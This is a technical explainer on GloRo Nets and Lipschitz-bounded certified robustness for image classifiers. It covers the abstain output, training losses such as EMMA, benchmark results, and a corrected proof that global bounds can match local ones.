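The 2021 paper certifies a prediction only if y_j is strictly greater than y_⊥, and it defines local robustness over the closed ball of radius ε, which includes points at a distance of exactly ε. Both choices matter in the example if we set ε to the certified radius, 0.4/√2. Then y_⊥ is exactly 2.0, equal to the winning score. An image at distance ε could move h to (1.6, 1.6), where classes 1 and 2 tie, and the predicted class would then depend on a convention such as taking the class that comes first in the list. If the convention favoured the runner-up, a certificate for the closed ball would be wrong, so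 the network has to abstain.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which brought the method to ImageNet, uses a different rule. It accepts the class if y_j ≥ y_⊥ and defines local robustness only for points at a distance of less than ε, so the ball is open. This rule is also sound. At any point strictly inside the ball, a margin with a positive bound shrinks by less than εK_ij, so a lead of exactly εK_ij cannot fall to zero.

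Accepting equality while claiming the closed ball would be unsound. The choice between open and closed balls also affects global robustness. If a network tests open balls of radius ε/2, the midpoint argument covers only pairs of inputs less than ε apart, because the midpoint of a pair exactly ε apart lies on the edge of both balls.

Exact equality between y_j and y_⊥ is rare enough that the choice of rule should hardly affect any reported accuracy. A tie between two class scores can't be dismissed as rare, because an attacker can search for an image that produces one. Such an image lies on a decision boundary, where both rules give ⊥ as long as K_ij is positive, because y_⊥ then exceeds the tied scores by at least εK_ij. Tobler and colleagues found that the original released code handled this case incorrectly.

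### Why ⊥ can appear far from any boundary

If an image is within ε of a decision boundary, a GloRo Net outputs ⊥, because F is not locally robust there and the theorem rules out any other output. The network can also output ⊥ for images farther than ε from a boundary, because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The test is therefore incomplete.

One reason the network can abstain on a robust image is a loose bound on the lower layers. If the layers below the last in the example never enlarge a change, no change smaller than 0.57 can alter the prediction. But if the product bound for those layers is 2, then at ε = 0.3, y_⊥ = 1.2 + 0.3 × 2.83 ≈ 2.05, and the network abstains even though the image is robust at nearly twice that radius.

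A second cause is that a global bound has to cover the point in the input space where the network's output changes fastest, even if that point looks nothing like a photograph.

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the test is incomplete, meaning it can reject points that are robust. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with two inputs and two classes, whose scores are 0 and max(x₁, x₂). The second class wins when either input is positive, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The margin has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product bound equals this constant. At the point (0.24, 0.24), the second class scores 0.24. With ε = 0.25, the abstain score is 0.25, so the network abstains, even though the nearest boundary point, the corner, is 0.34 away. A local bound would not help,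 since the slope of the margin near (0.24, 0.24) is also 1.

The margin measures the larger of the two coordinates, but the distance to a corner depends on both, so other points along the diagonal remain uncertified up to √2·ε from the corner.

The effect grows with the number of surfaces that meet at a corner. Leino calculated that when d surfaces meet at right angles, uncertified points can lie as far as √d·ε from the boundary, or 10ε for a hundred surfaces. The test certifies nothing inside the cube with sides of length ε directly opposite such a corner, but only the points within ε of the corner are fragile. These points make up 79% of the cube with two surfaces and about 0.25% with ten, so with ten surfaces nearly every abstention in the cube is unnecessary.

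These corners come from activation functions such as ReLU and MinMax, which build scores out of flat pieces. Certification is exact when the margin grows at the same rate as the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to come close to this, called signed distance classifiers. In the ideal two-class case, the score difference at each point equals the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The certified radius is then the size of the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the network outputs ⊥ only when the image is within ε of another class.

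## Training a network not to abstain

The theorem about ⊥ holds for any weights, so training affects only how often the network can give a certificate, not whether the certificate is sound. Leino and colleagues tested a network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, and 96.9% under a projected gradient descent attack, but its verified-robust accuracy was 0.0% because its Lipschitz bound was far too large.

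### A zero at the end of each label

A classifier usually learns from labels that list a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. For a GloRo Net, the training program appends a 0 for ⊥ to each label, so ⊥ is never the correct answer. With three classes, an image of class 1 has the label (1, 0, 0, 0).

The program then minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, over all the outputs including ⊥. It first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

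p_i = exp(y_i) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_m) + exp(y_⊥)).

If t is the true class, the loss is −log p_t, which is zero when p_t is 1 and grows as p_t falls. In the example from the previous section, the three classes score 2.0, 1.2 and −2.0, and the abstain score at ε = 0.25 is 1.91.

| Output | Score | Probability without ⊥ | Probability with ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Class 2 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
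| Class 3 | −2.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ⊥ | 1.91 | none | 0.38 |

If class 1 is correct, the loss is 0.384 without ⊥ and 0.867 with it. The network already certifies this image, but only just, so most of the loss comes from how close ⊥ is to winning. Adding ⊥ reduces the probabilities of the ordinary classes in equal proportion, which gives the identity

−log p_t = (ordinary cross-entropy) − log(1 − p_⊥).

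Here the two terms are 0.384 and 0.483. The first falls as the network separates the correct class from the others, and the second falls as ⊥ becomes less likely.

### What the gradient changes

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a score is that output's probability minus its entry in the label. For class 1 this is 0.42 − 1 = −0.58, so gradient descent raises the score. For ⊥ it is +0.38, so gradient descent lowers it. But ⊥ has no weights of its own, and its score in the example is

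y_⊥ = y_2 + ε · ‖w_1 − w_2‖ · K_low.

Training can lower y_⊥ only by lowering the parts of this sum. The gradient on the score of class 2, the closest rival, triples because the 0.38 from y_⊥ is added to its own 0.19. The gradient on K_low, the bound on the layers below the last, is 0.38 × 0.25 × 1.41 ≈ 0.135, so reducing K_low from 2 to 1.9 would cut the loss by about 0.013. Training also shrinks the distance between the two weight vectors.

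K_low is a product of spectral norms, so the pressure to reduce it affects every layer. Within a layer, it acts only on the direction that the matrix stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues considered this an advantage of training with a Lipschitz bound. A network trained this way can still shrink the features it does not need, whereas some other methods force every layer to preserve all distances.

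Ordinary cross-entropy, by contrast, tends to make the weights larger. Multiplying the last layer in the example by ten changes no prediction, but lowers the ordinary loss from 0.38 to 0.0003. With ⊥ added at ε = 0.3, where this network abstains, the loss is 0.92, and the same multiplication raises it to 0.97. Multiplying by a hundred instead raises it to 4.86. Scaling cannot turn an abstention into an answer, because it doesn't change the certified radius.

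⊥ is less helpful on images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the true class in the example is class 2. The network predicts class 1, so y_⊥ is built from the score of class 2, and lowering y_⊥ also lowers the correct score. The upward push on class 2 is 0.43, compared with 0.69 without ⊥. This push can never turn negative, because p_t and p_⊥ together are at most 1, but ⊥ slows the correction of mistakes. This may be one reason why a few epochs of ordinary training at the start can help. Leino and colleagues used 20 such epochs for their CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU activations.

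### No image has ⊥ as its label

No training example is labelled ⊥, so the network does not learn when to abstain. Training pushes it to give a certified answer for every image in the training set, including blurred, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. It outputs ⊥ wherever training has not produced a large enough margin to certify an answer.

The loss also does not favour abstaining over making a mistake. It depends only on p_t, so a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.3 has the same loss whether the remaining 0.7 is on ⊥ or on a wrong class. To teach a network to abstain on hard cases, a designer would have to make the loss lower for abstaining than for answering wrongly.

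The training radius limits what the network can learn. Tsuzuku and colleagues pointed out that for an extremely large radius the best solution is a constant function, since any slope would make the required margin enormous. They described training with a margin as an interpolation between an expressive but steep function and this constant one.

### Weighing correct answers against certified ones

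Plain cross-entropy was enough for competitive results, but Leino and colleagues obtained higher verified-robust accuracy with a second loss. They adapted it from TRADES, a method of adversarial training that treats accuracy and stability as separate goals:

L(x, t) = CE(f(x), t) + λ · KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)).

CE is cross-entropy without ⊥, f̄ is the network with ⊥, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight of the second term is λ. The original TRADES uses an attack to search for a harmful change to the image, so its loss can underestimate how fragile the prediction is. The version with ⊥ overestimates the fragility because it uses a Lipschitz bound, which covers every possible change.

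Because ⊥ takes probability from all the classes in equal proportion, the second term is a function of p_⊥ alone, though its exact size depends on a convention. As written, the divergence is infinite because f gives ⊥ a probability of zero, so a program has to replace that zero with a small positive number. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence equals the finite value −log(1 − p_⊥), and at λ = 1 the whole loss is then identical to plain cross-entropy with ⊥. Raising λ gives certification more weight relative to correct answers.

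The second term does not use the label, so even on a misclassified image it makes ⊥ less likely and the wrong answer easier to certify. Leino and colleagues described it as assuming that the underlying model's prediction is correct. They found that KL divergence gave the best results, although in many cases using cross-entropy for both terms worked as well.

### Bounds, schedules and activations

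Every change to the weights changes the Lipschitz bound, so the program must re-estimate the spectral norm of each layer at every training step. Power iteration starts with some vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, scales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it approaches the spectral norm from below. If W doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, a starting vector of two equal numbers gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00.

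GloRo training reuses the vector from the previous step, because starting afresh each time would need many repetitions. The weights change only slightly between steps, so the old vector still points in nearly the right direction. Leino and colleagues tried one, two, five and ten repetitions per step, and used five for their best networks. The extra memory is about what the network needs to process one more image.

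An estimate after so few repetitions can be too low, so during training the network may seem to certify images that it cannot. This does not invalidate the final certificates, because a program recomputes the bounds after training.

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that strong regularisation at the start could make training unstable, so they increased the radius linearly over the first five epochs. Leino and colleagues compared a constant radius with linear and logarithmic increases. For their CIFAR-10 network, the radius grew logarithmically from zero to 36/255 over the first half of training. Increasing λ during training often made a schedule for the radius unnecessary. On Tiny-ImageNet, λ rose from 1.2 to 10 over 800 epochs, while on CIFAR-10 it stayed at 1.2.

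The training radius can also be larger than the test radius. The MNIST network tested at 1.58, for example, was trained at 1.74. This leaves some slack, since a network's margins tend to be smaller on new images than on its training images.

The activation function affects training as well as the tightness of the product bound. ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so part of the gradient disappears at each layer during backpropagation. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but in a GloRo Net larger weights raise the Lipschitz bound used for certification. MinMax only reorders its inputs, so the gradient keeps its full length. GloRo Nets had verified-robust accuracy several percentage points higher with MinMax than with ReLU.

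### The difference from Lipschitz-margin training

Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018, adds √2·εL to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. In the example, this adds 1.0 at ε = 0.25, so the scores become 2.0, 2.2 and −1.0. A GloRo Net leaves the class scores unchanged and adds one output, which is set only by the rival class that comes closest to overtaking the predicted class.

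The two losses can differ greatly when there are many classes. Suppose there are 200 classes, the correct one scores 10, the others score 0, and a margin of 5 is enough for a certificate. The image is certified with twice the margin it needs. With ⊥, the loss is about 0.016. Under Lipschitz-margin training, each of the 199 wrong scores rises to 5. Each adds very little to the loss, but together they bring it to 0.85, so training would keep pushing all of them down. Leino and colleagues regarded this as a flaw because the extra pressure falls on classes whose boundaries are far from the image.

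Leino and colleagues listed a verified-robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training and 58.4% for their own network. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the accuracies were 40.6% and 62.8%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the loss because they come from different papers with different networks and data preparation, and Leino and colleagues called such comparisons rough.

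### The results of 2021

The 2021 paper mainly compared GloRo Nets with two other training methods that give deterministic certificates. KW, by Wong and colleagues, trains against a relaxed version of the exact verification problem. BCP, published by Lee and colleagues in 2020, uses local Lipschitz bounds. The table gives the verified-robust accuracy of each method, the clean accuracy of the GloRo Net, and the result for randomized smoothing, whose certificates are probabilistic.

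| Dataset and radius | GloRo, clean | GloRo, VRA | KW, VRA | BCP, VRA | Smoothing, VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 84.7% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | out of memory | 20.1% | 16.9% |

GloRo Nets had the highest deterministic result in every row, with the largest lead on MNIST at the larger radius. Some of this lead came from the MinMax activation. KW and BCP used ReLU, and neither supports MinMax without substantial changes. With ReLU, GloRo Nets still matched or beat both.

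An appendix to the same paper lists two methods that scored higher on CIFAR-10 than the GloRo Net's 58.4%. BCOP reached 58.7% and Cayley 59.1%, both with layers built to preserve distances. In 2023, Hu and colleagues reported 60.0% for the GloRo Net with the same design and the same clean accuracy. Differences of one or two points between these methods are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

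Robust training lowered clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the same design with ordinary training reached 85.7%, almost nine points more than the GloRo Net. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ordinarily trained network reached 35.9% and the GloRo Net 35.5%, both poor by the standards of ordinary image classifiers.

Training took much less time than with the other two methods. The totals below are the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs. KW ran on a different graphics card, so its times are only roughly comparable.

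| Method | CIFAR-10, total training time | CIFAR-10, memory per image | Tiny-ImageNet, total training time | Tiny-ImageNet, memory per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 MB | 10 minutes | 6.7 MB |
| GloRo | 1.5 hours | 3.6 MB | 9 hours | 10.4 MB |
| BCP | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB | 23 hours | 715 MB |
| KW | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB | out of memory | out of memory |

A GloRo Net takes longer to train than an ordinary network mainly because it runs for more epochs, 800 instead of 115 on CIFAR-10. The time gap between GloRo Nets and the other methods is wider for certification than for training, as the previous section shows.

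### A rival that keeps changing

The abstain score depends on one rival at a time. This spares distant classes, but it causes a problem when several classes are close.

Suppose the three scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.19, with class 1 correct and the same margin bound for both rivals, 2.83 as before. At ε = 0.3 the network abstains, and class 2 determines the score of ⊥. The downward push is therefore 0.51 on class 2 but only 0.15 on class 3, although their scores are almost equal. If gradient descent moved the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, class 2 would drop to 1.15 and class 3 to 1.175. Class 3 would then determine ⊥ and receive most of the push in the next step. This alternation is harmless with two rivals, but with hundreds of classes it may take many steps to push every close rival far enough away, and moving one boundary can undo progress on another.

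Hu and colleagues trained residual networks with the TRADES-style loss and measured how often an image's second-highest-scoring class changed from one epoch to the next. Over the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed for more than 30% of the images in each epoch. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it changed for only about 10%.

### The EMMA loss

Hu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that they named Efficient Margin Maximization, or EMMA, which pushes against all the wrong classes at once. For an image of true class t, the program first computes the radius at which it could certify the true class against each rival i:

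r_i = (y_t − y_i) / K_ti.

It then limits this radius to the range from 0 to ε. If ε_i is the result, the loss is

−log [ exp(y_t) / (exp(y_t) + Σ exp(y_i + ε_i · K_ti)) ],

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. There is no ⊥ in this formula. The score of each rival rises by the most that the rival could gain on the true class within a distance of ε_i. The effect depends on how far behind the rival is.

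| Position of rival i | Value of ε_i | Rival's score in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the true class | 0 | y_i |
| Behind, but not certified at ε | r_i | exactly y_t |
| Certified at ε | ε | y_i + εK_ti, which is below y_t |

The middle row follows from the definition of r_i, since y_i + r_i · K_ti = y_i + (y_t − y_i) = y_t. Until a rival is certified at ε, its score in the loss equals the true class's score. In the example with scores 2.0, 1.2 and 1.19, both rivals therefore count as 2.0 at ε = 0.3, so all three probabilities are 1/3 and the downward push on each rival is 0.33.

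Because of this equality, if the program treated ε_i as a function of the scores, y_i + ε_i · K_ti would reduce to y_t, and y_i would vanish from the loss. The loss would then provide no gradient to lower the rival's score or the Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at ε_i, so the program uses the current value of ε_i but treats it as a constant when it computes the weight updates.

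As a side effect, the loss can stay constant while the network improves. On Tiny-ImageNet, if the true class leads all 199 wrong classes but is not certified against any of them at radius ε, the loss is log 200 ≈ 5.3 regardless of the margins. It starts to fall only when the true class is certified against at least one of them.

The limits on ε_i give each image and rival class its own schedule. When the network ranks a rival above the true class, ε_i is 0 and the loss treats that rival as ordinary cross-entropy would, so training corrects the mistake first. As the true class's margin over the rival grows, ε_i rises until it reaches ε, and the pressure on the Lipschitz bound rises in proportion to ε_i. Hu and colleagues also kept a general schedule for ε itself, which rises from a tenth of the test radius to twice the test radius during the first half of training.

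EMMA is closer to Lipschitz-margin training than to the loss with ⊥, because it raises the score of every wrong class. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already used an early form of the limited radius. To stabilise training, they multiplied the added margin by a factor between 0 and 1, which depended on the smallest margin between the true class and any wrong class. As in EMMA, they stopped the gradient at this factor. They used one factor for all the wrong classes of an image, while EMMA uses a separate radius for each wrong class and the tighter margin bound K_ti in place of √2·L.

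Hu and colleagues also tried adding the full margin εK_ti to every rival from the start. This regularised the network so strongly that training required weaker data augmentation (fewer random changes to the training images) or a smaller training radius. The network then overfitted and performed worse overall than with EMMA.

Leino and colleagues had counted it as an advantage of ⊥ that training does not push against distant classes, but EMMA does push against them. When the network beats 199 wrong classes by twice the necessary margin, EMMA's loss is 0.85, the same as for Lipschitz-margin training. To compare EMMA with the ⊥ loss, Hu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and LiResNet, a residual network described in a later section, with each loss at a radius of 36/255.

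| Dataset | Network | TRADES-style loss with ⊥, clean | TRADES-style loss with ⊥, VRA | EMMA, clean | EMMA, VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 71.7% | 58.8% | 72.5% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6% | 66.2% | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 53.4% | 34.0% | 50.6% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8% | 37.3% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional | 42.2% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
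| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8% | 28.8% | 43.6% | 30.3% |

For LiResNet, the gain in verified-robust accuracy grew with the number of classes, from 0.1 points with ten classes to 0.5 with a hundred and 1.5 with two hundred. This fits the explanation about changing rivals, but the evidence is weak. The convolutional network's gains did not rise steadily (0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points), and an appendix to the same paper gives 30.0% instead of 30.3% for the last row. On CIFAR-10, switching from the convolutional network to LiResNet gained more than seven points with either loss, much more than changing the loss did.

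On the two datasets with more classes, EMMA also lowered clean accuracy by two to four points, but the networks certified a larger share of the images they classified correctly. With LiResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, the share of images that the network got right but did not certify fell from 17% to about 13%.

EMMA changes only the training. Once the weights are final, the network has its ⊥ output and its certificates as before.

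### Limited capacity and later losses

The training loss affects how margin is distributed among the training images, but the network's capacity limits how much margin there is to distribute. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that networks with a small Lipschitz bound have too little capacity to give every training image a large margin. They proved a lower limit on the average margin loss, which penalises images whose margin falls short of a target, and showed that this limit rises as the network's capacity falls.

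They concluded that training should not use capacity on images that already have more than enough margin. Their logit annealing loss, as Brau and colleagues summarise it, pushes less on an image once its margin comfortably exceeds the target, leaving more capacity for the others. EMMA stops increasing the required radius at ε, but in the example with 200 classes its loss was still 0.85 on an image with twice the required margin.

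EMMA nevertheless remains in use. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used it to train networks that certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 and 35.0% of Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, without synthetic training images. The GloRo Nets of 2021 had reached 58.4% and 22.4%. Most of the difference probably comes from the network, which has 256 million parameters, compared with about 2 million in 2021. A smaller LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues trained a network of 68 million parameters with logit annealing and reached 70.6%, but the two designs differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from this comparison which loss is better.

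## Whether one global bound is enough

A GloRo Net uses the same Lipschitz bounds for every image, and those bounds must hold across the whole input space, even where the scores change fastest. Certifying one image only requires a bound on how fast the scores change within ε of it. The exact local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one, so using it would certify every image that the global constant certifies, and perhaps many more.

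### The case against a global bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared the global product bound with Fast-Lip, their method for bounding the local Lipschitz constant, on fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way. For 100 test images, they used each method to compute a radius within which no ℓ2 change could make the network classify the image as a randomly chosen other class. They also ran an attack to find the smallest change that did. The table gives the averages.

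| Network | Radius from global product | Radius from local bound | Smallest change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.00029 | 0.0041 | 0.97 |

On the seven-layer network, the global product guaranteed a radius more than 3,000 times smaller than the change the attack needed. The local bound guaranteed a radius 14 times larger than the product did, but still about 240 times smaller than the attack's change.

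A computed local bound can be looser than the global product, because computing the exact local constant is NP-complete and programs have to approximate it. On a four-layer MNIST network, with the least likely class as the target, the local method Fast-Lip gave an average radius of 0.074, while the global product gave 0.237. In deep networks, Fast-Lip often cannot determine whether a neuron in the last few layers is on or off, so it has to allow for both.

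Local methods have improved. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified local bounds that approach the network's actual slope at a point as the region around that point shrinks. On one of its test networks, that slope was 0.0015, while the product bound was about 30 billion.

Huster and colleagues objected to the product bound rather than to global constants. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST with a penalty on the product of its spectral norms. Strengthening the penalty at first let them certify robustness to larger input changes, but beyond a point it only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, and adding layers helped only a little. They concluded that the networks were underfitting, because ReLU networks with a small product bound can compute too few functions.

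They also proved that a good global constant is possible in principle. If the images of two classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies all of them correctly, and no change smaller than c/2 alters any of its answers.

### Theorem 3 of the 2021 paper

Leino and colleagues connected this kind of result to local bounds. Let f be a classifier with a single score that predicts class 1 when f(x) > 0 and class 0 otherwise. Let K_L(x, ε) be its local Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius ε around x, and let S be a finite set of points that the local test certifies:

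|f(x)| > ε · K_L(x, ε) for every x in S.

Theorem 3 states that there is another classifier g, with global Lipschitz constant K_G, that makes the same predictions as f on S and satisfies

|g(x)| > ε · K_G for every x in S.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let S contain 0.4, in class 0, and 0.7, in class 1, and let ε be 0.1. Suppose f equals −1 up to 0.54, rises to 1 at 0.56, and stays at 1. Around both points f is constant, so its local constant is 0 and the local test certifies them. Its global constant is 100, so the global test requires a score of 10 and certifies neither point, because f only reaches 1.

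Now let g(x) = (x − 0.55)/0.1. It changes sign at the same place as f, so the two classifiers agree on every input. The slope of g is 10 everywhere, so the global test requires a score above 1 in absolute value, and the two points pass with scores of −1.5 and 1.5. The global test fails on f only because all of f's change occurs within a very short distance.

### The proof

The proof builds such a g for any finite set S.

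1. The local test certifies every point of S, so f is ε-locally robust at each one. By the midpoint argument, any two points of S with different labels are more than 2ε apart. This is Lemma 1 of the paper.
2. Divide the input space into cells, one for each point of S, so that each cell contains the inputs closer to its own point than to any other point of S. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi tessellation. Let B be the set of walls between cells whose points have different labels.
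3. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of B. Define g(x) as d(x)/ε if x lies in the cell of a class 1 point, and as −d(x)/ε otherwise.
4. The Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. If x and x′ are on the same side of B, then d(x) and d(x′) differ by at most ‖x − x′‖, because one route from x to B goes through x′. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses B at some point c. Then d(x) + d(x′) ≤ ‖x − c‖ + ‖c − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.
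5. Every point of S is more than ε from B. Any point b on B lies on a wall between two cells whose points have different labels, and it is equally far from both of those points. Since they are more than 2ε apart, b is more than ε from each. No other point of S is closer to b than these two.
6. Therefore |g(p)| = d(p)/ε > 1 ≥ ε · K_G for every p in S.

Step 5 of the printed proof mistakenly puts the two points at least ε apart, which would only guarantee that the wall is at least ε/2 from each of them. The argument needs them to be more than 2ε apart, as Lemma 1 shows. Using Lemma 1 also fixes the last line, which ends with "at least" although the theorem requires a strict inequality.

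### More than two classes

For several classes, Leino and colleagues give the class of the cell containing x a score of d(x)/ε and every other class a score of 0. On the way from one class's region to another's, the first class's score falls to zero before the second's starts to rise. The difference between any two scores therefore changes at a rate of at most 1/ε, so K_ij = 1/ε and the required lead is 1, which every point of S exceeds.

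The simpler test with K_i + K_j does not work with these scores. Each score on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 1/ε, so the test requires a lead of 2. In the example, the point 0.4 has scores of 1.5 and 0, so the margin test certifies it but the simpler test rejects it. To guarantee a lead of 2, points of different classes would have to be more than 4ε apart instead of 2ε.

Different scores avoid this problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) scores each class by the distance from x to the nearest example of that class and picks the class with the smallest distance. If we reverse the sign so that the highest score wins, each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An example's own class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2ε, so the lead exceeds 2ε, which equals ε(K_i + K_j). At 0.4 the scores are 0 and −0.3, and the required lead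 is 0.2. The theorem therefore holds for both formulas, but the scores in the 2021 proof work only with the margin bound.

Yang and colleagues presented their function as locally Lipschitz, and Leino and colleagues cite them for the point that a local bound is enough. But the inequality in Yang and colleagues' proof holds for any two inputs, so the function is also globally Lipschitz.

### What the theorem leaves open

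Theorem 3 covers only the points of S. Elsewhere g can disagree with f, because the walls depend on S and not on f's decision boundary. Leino removed this restriction in 2023 for any classifier built from Lipschitz scores, by giving the predicted class a new score equal to the exact distance from x to the decision boundary and every other class a score of 0. The margin bound is then 1, and the global test certifies every point at least ε from the boundary. The predictions do not change anywhere, and the test is sound and complete.

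Both theorems prove that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it. The function in the 2021 proof gives a new image the label of the nearest image in S. Huster and colleagues warned that their similar construction would probably generalise poorly. Leino and colleagues acknowledged that networks like the one in their theorem might be hard to obtain by training.

The theorems also use the true Lipschitz constant, while a GloRo Net uses the product bound. Consider three points on a line, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, with labels 0, 1 and 0. The distance function rises to a peak at 0.3 and then falls, like an upside-down |x|. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies all three points for any radius below 0.15. A network that builds |x| from two ReLUs has a product bound of 2, which halves this limit to 0.075. With MinMax, the product bound is exact and the limit stays at 0.15.

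### Corners need extra capacity

Even MinMax networks can't compute the distance function in Leino's theorem exactly. Around a corner in the decision boundary, the inputs exactly ε away form an arc. ReLU and MinMax networks compute piecewise linear scores, so the border of the certified region, where the margin equals εK, consists of straight edges and can't match the arc. If the boundary has such a corner, no choice of weights lets the global test certify every robust point.

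A test that uses exact local Lipschitz constants can still reject robust points. Leino considered the inputs exactly ε from the decision boundary. If the local constant is the same at all of them, the local test is no better than the global one. If it varies, it must jump, because the network has only finitely many slopes. Near the jump, on the side with the larger constant, the test rejects a robust point.

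More flat pieces approximate the arc better. In the earlier example, where the score was max(x₁, x₂), the network abstained at (0.24, 0.24) with ε = 0.25, although the point is 0.34 from the boundary. Adding a third piece makes the score the largest of x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The boundary does not move and the true Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the score at this point rises to 0.34, which is enough to certify it. Uncertified points now extend at most 1.08ε from the corner instead of 1.41ε.

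However, if the first layer computes all three quantities directly, its spectral norm is √2. The product bound grows by the same factor, so the required lead becomes 0.354 and the network still abstains. To benefit from the extra piece, the network has to compute the same score in a less direct way that keeps the product bound near 1.

Leino tested whether GloRo Nets need extra capacity by training small ones on artificial two-dimensional data, arranged around a right-angled corner so that every point was robust. Two hidden neurons are enough to draw the boundary. A trained network with 20 hidden neurons had higher verified-robust accuracy than a hand-built one with two, but only a network with 200 came close to 100%. This toy problem doesn't show how much capacity an image classifier would need.

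Networks that were too small also moved the boundary, making the corner wider and easier to certify. On real images this would produce wrong answers instead of abstentions, and it may be one reason certified networks have low clean accuracy.

Extra capacity may also help less on new images. Training only rewards rounding corners near training images, so a test image near a different corner may get ⊥ even if the network's answer is correct and robust. Leino proposed smooth activation functions to avoid this. Randomized smoothing already produces curved boundaries because it averages over noise, and Leino suggested that this may be one reason for its higher certified accuracy.

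### How tight the bounds were in practice

Leino and colleagues measured how close their trained networks came to the ideal. To estimate the true global constant, they searched for two inputs whose margins differed as much as possible relative to the distance between the inputs. They ran the search from 100 random starting pairs and kept the largest ratio. This is a lower bound, because the true constant is at least as large as the ratio for any pair. For the local constant, they kept both inputs within ε of a test image and averaged the results over 100 images.

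| Dataset | Upper bound, ordinary training | Upper bound, GloRo | Global lower bound, GloRo | Average local lower bound, GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 1.58 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 1.9 (83%) | 0.8 (35%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 million | 15.8 | 11.0 (70%) | 3.7 (23%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22 million | 12.5 | 5.9 (47%) | 0.8 (6%) |

The percentages are shares of the GloRo Net's upper bound. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, a bound of 15.8 means a class needs a lead of about 2.2. For the ordinarily trained network, a class needs a lead of about 1.7 million.

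Under attack, that ordinary network classified only 31.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so no sound test could give it a higher verified-robust accuracy. The GloRo Net reached 58.4% with its global bound. On this dataset, training mattered more than the choice between local and global bounds.

The product bound became looser as the images got larger. Leino and colleagues gave two possible reasons besides the networks themselves. The search for a lower bound is harder in more dimensions, so the true constant may be closer to the upper bound than it appears in the table. They also wrote that training used fewer power iterations on the larger datasets, but they list five per step for all the MinMax networks in the table, so this can't explain the trend there.

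A tighter bound on a network's Lipschitz constant does not guarantee higher verified-robust accuracy. On MNIST, the ReLU version of the GloRo Net had a global lower bound of 3.0 and an upper bound of 3.2, which is tighter than for the MinMax version. But its verified-robust accuracy was at most 51.9%, compared with 62.8% for the MinMax version.

### What local bounds could still gain

Leino and colleagues calculated that replacing the upper bound of 15.8 on the network's global Lipschitz constant with the lower bound of 11.0 would raise verified-robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The 64% is an estimate of the most that the exact global constant could achieve on this network. It is not a certified result, because a lower bound on the constant cannot prove robustness.

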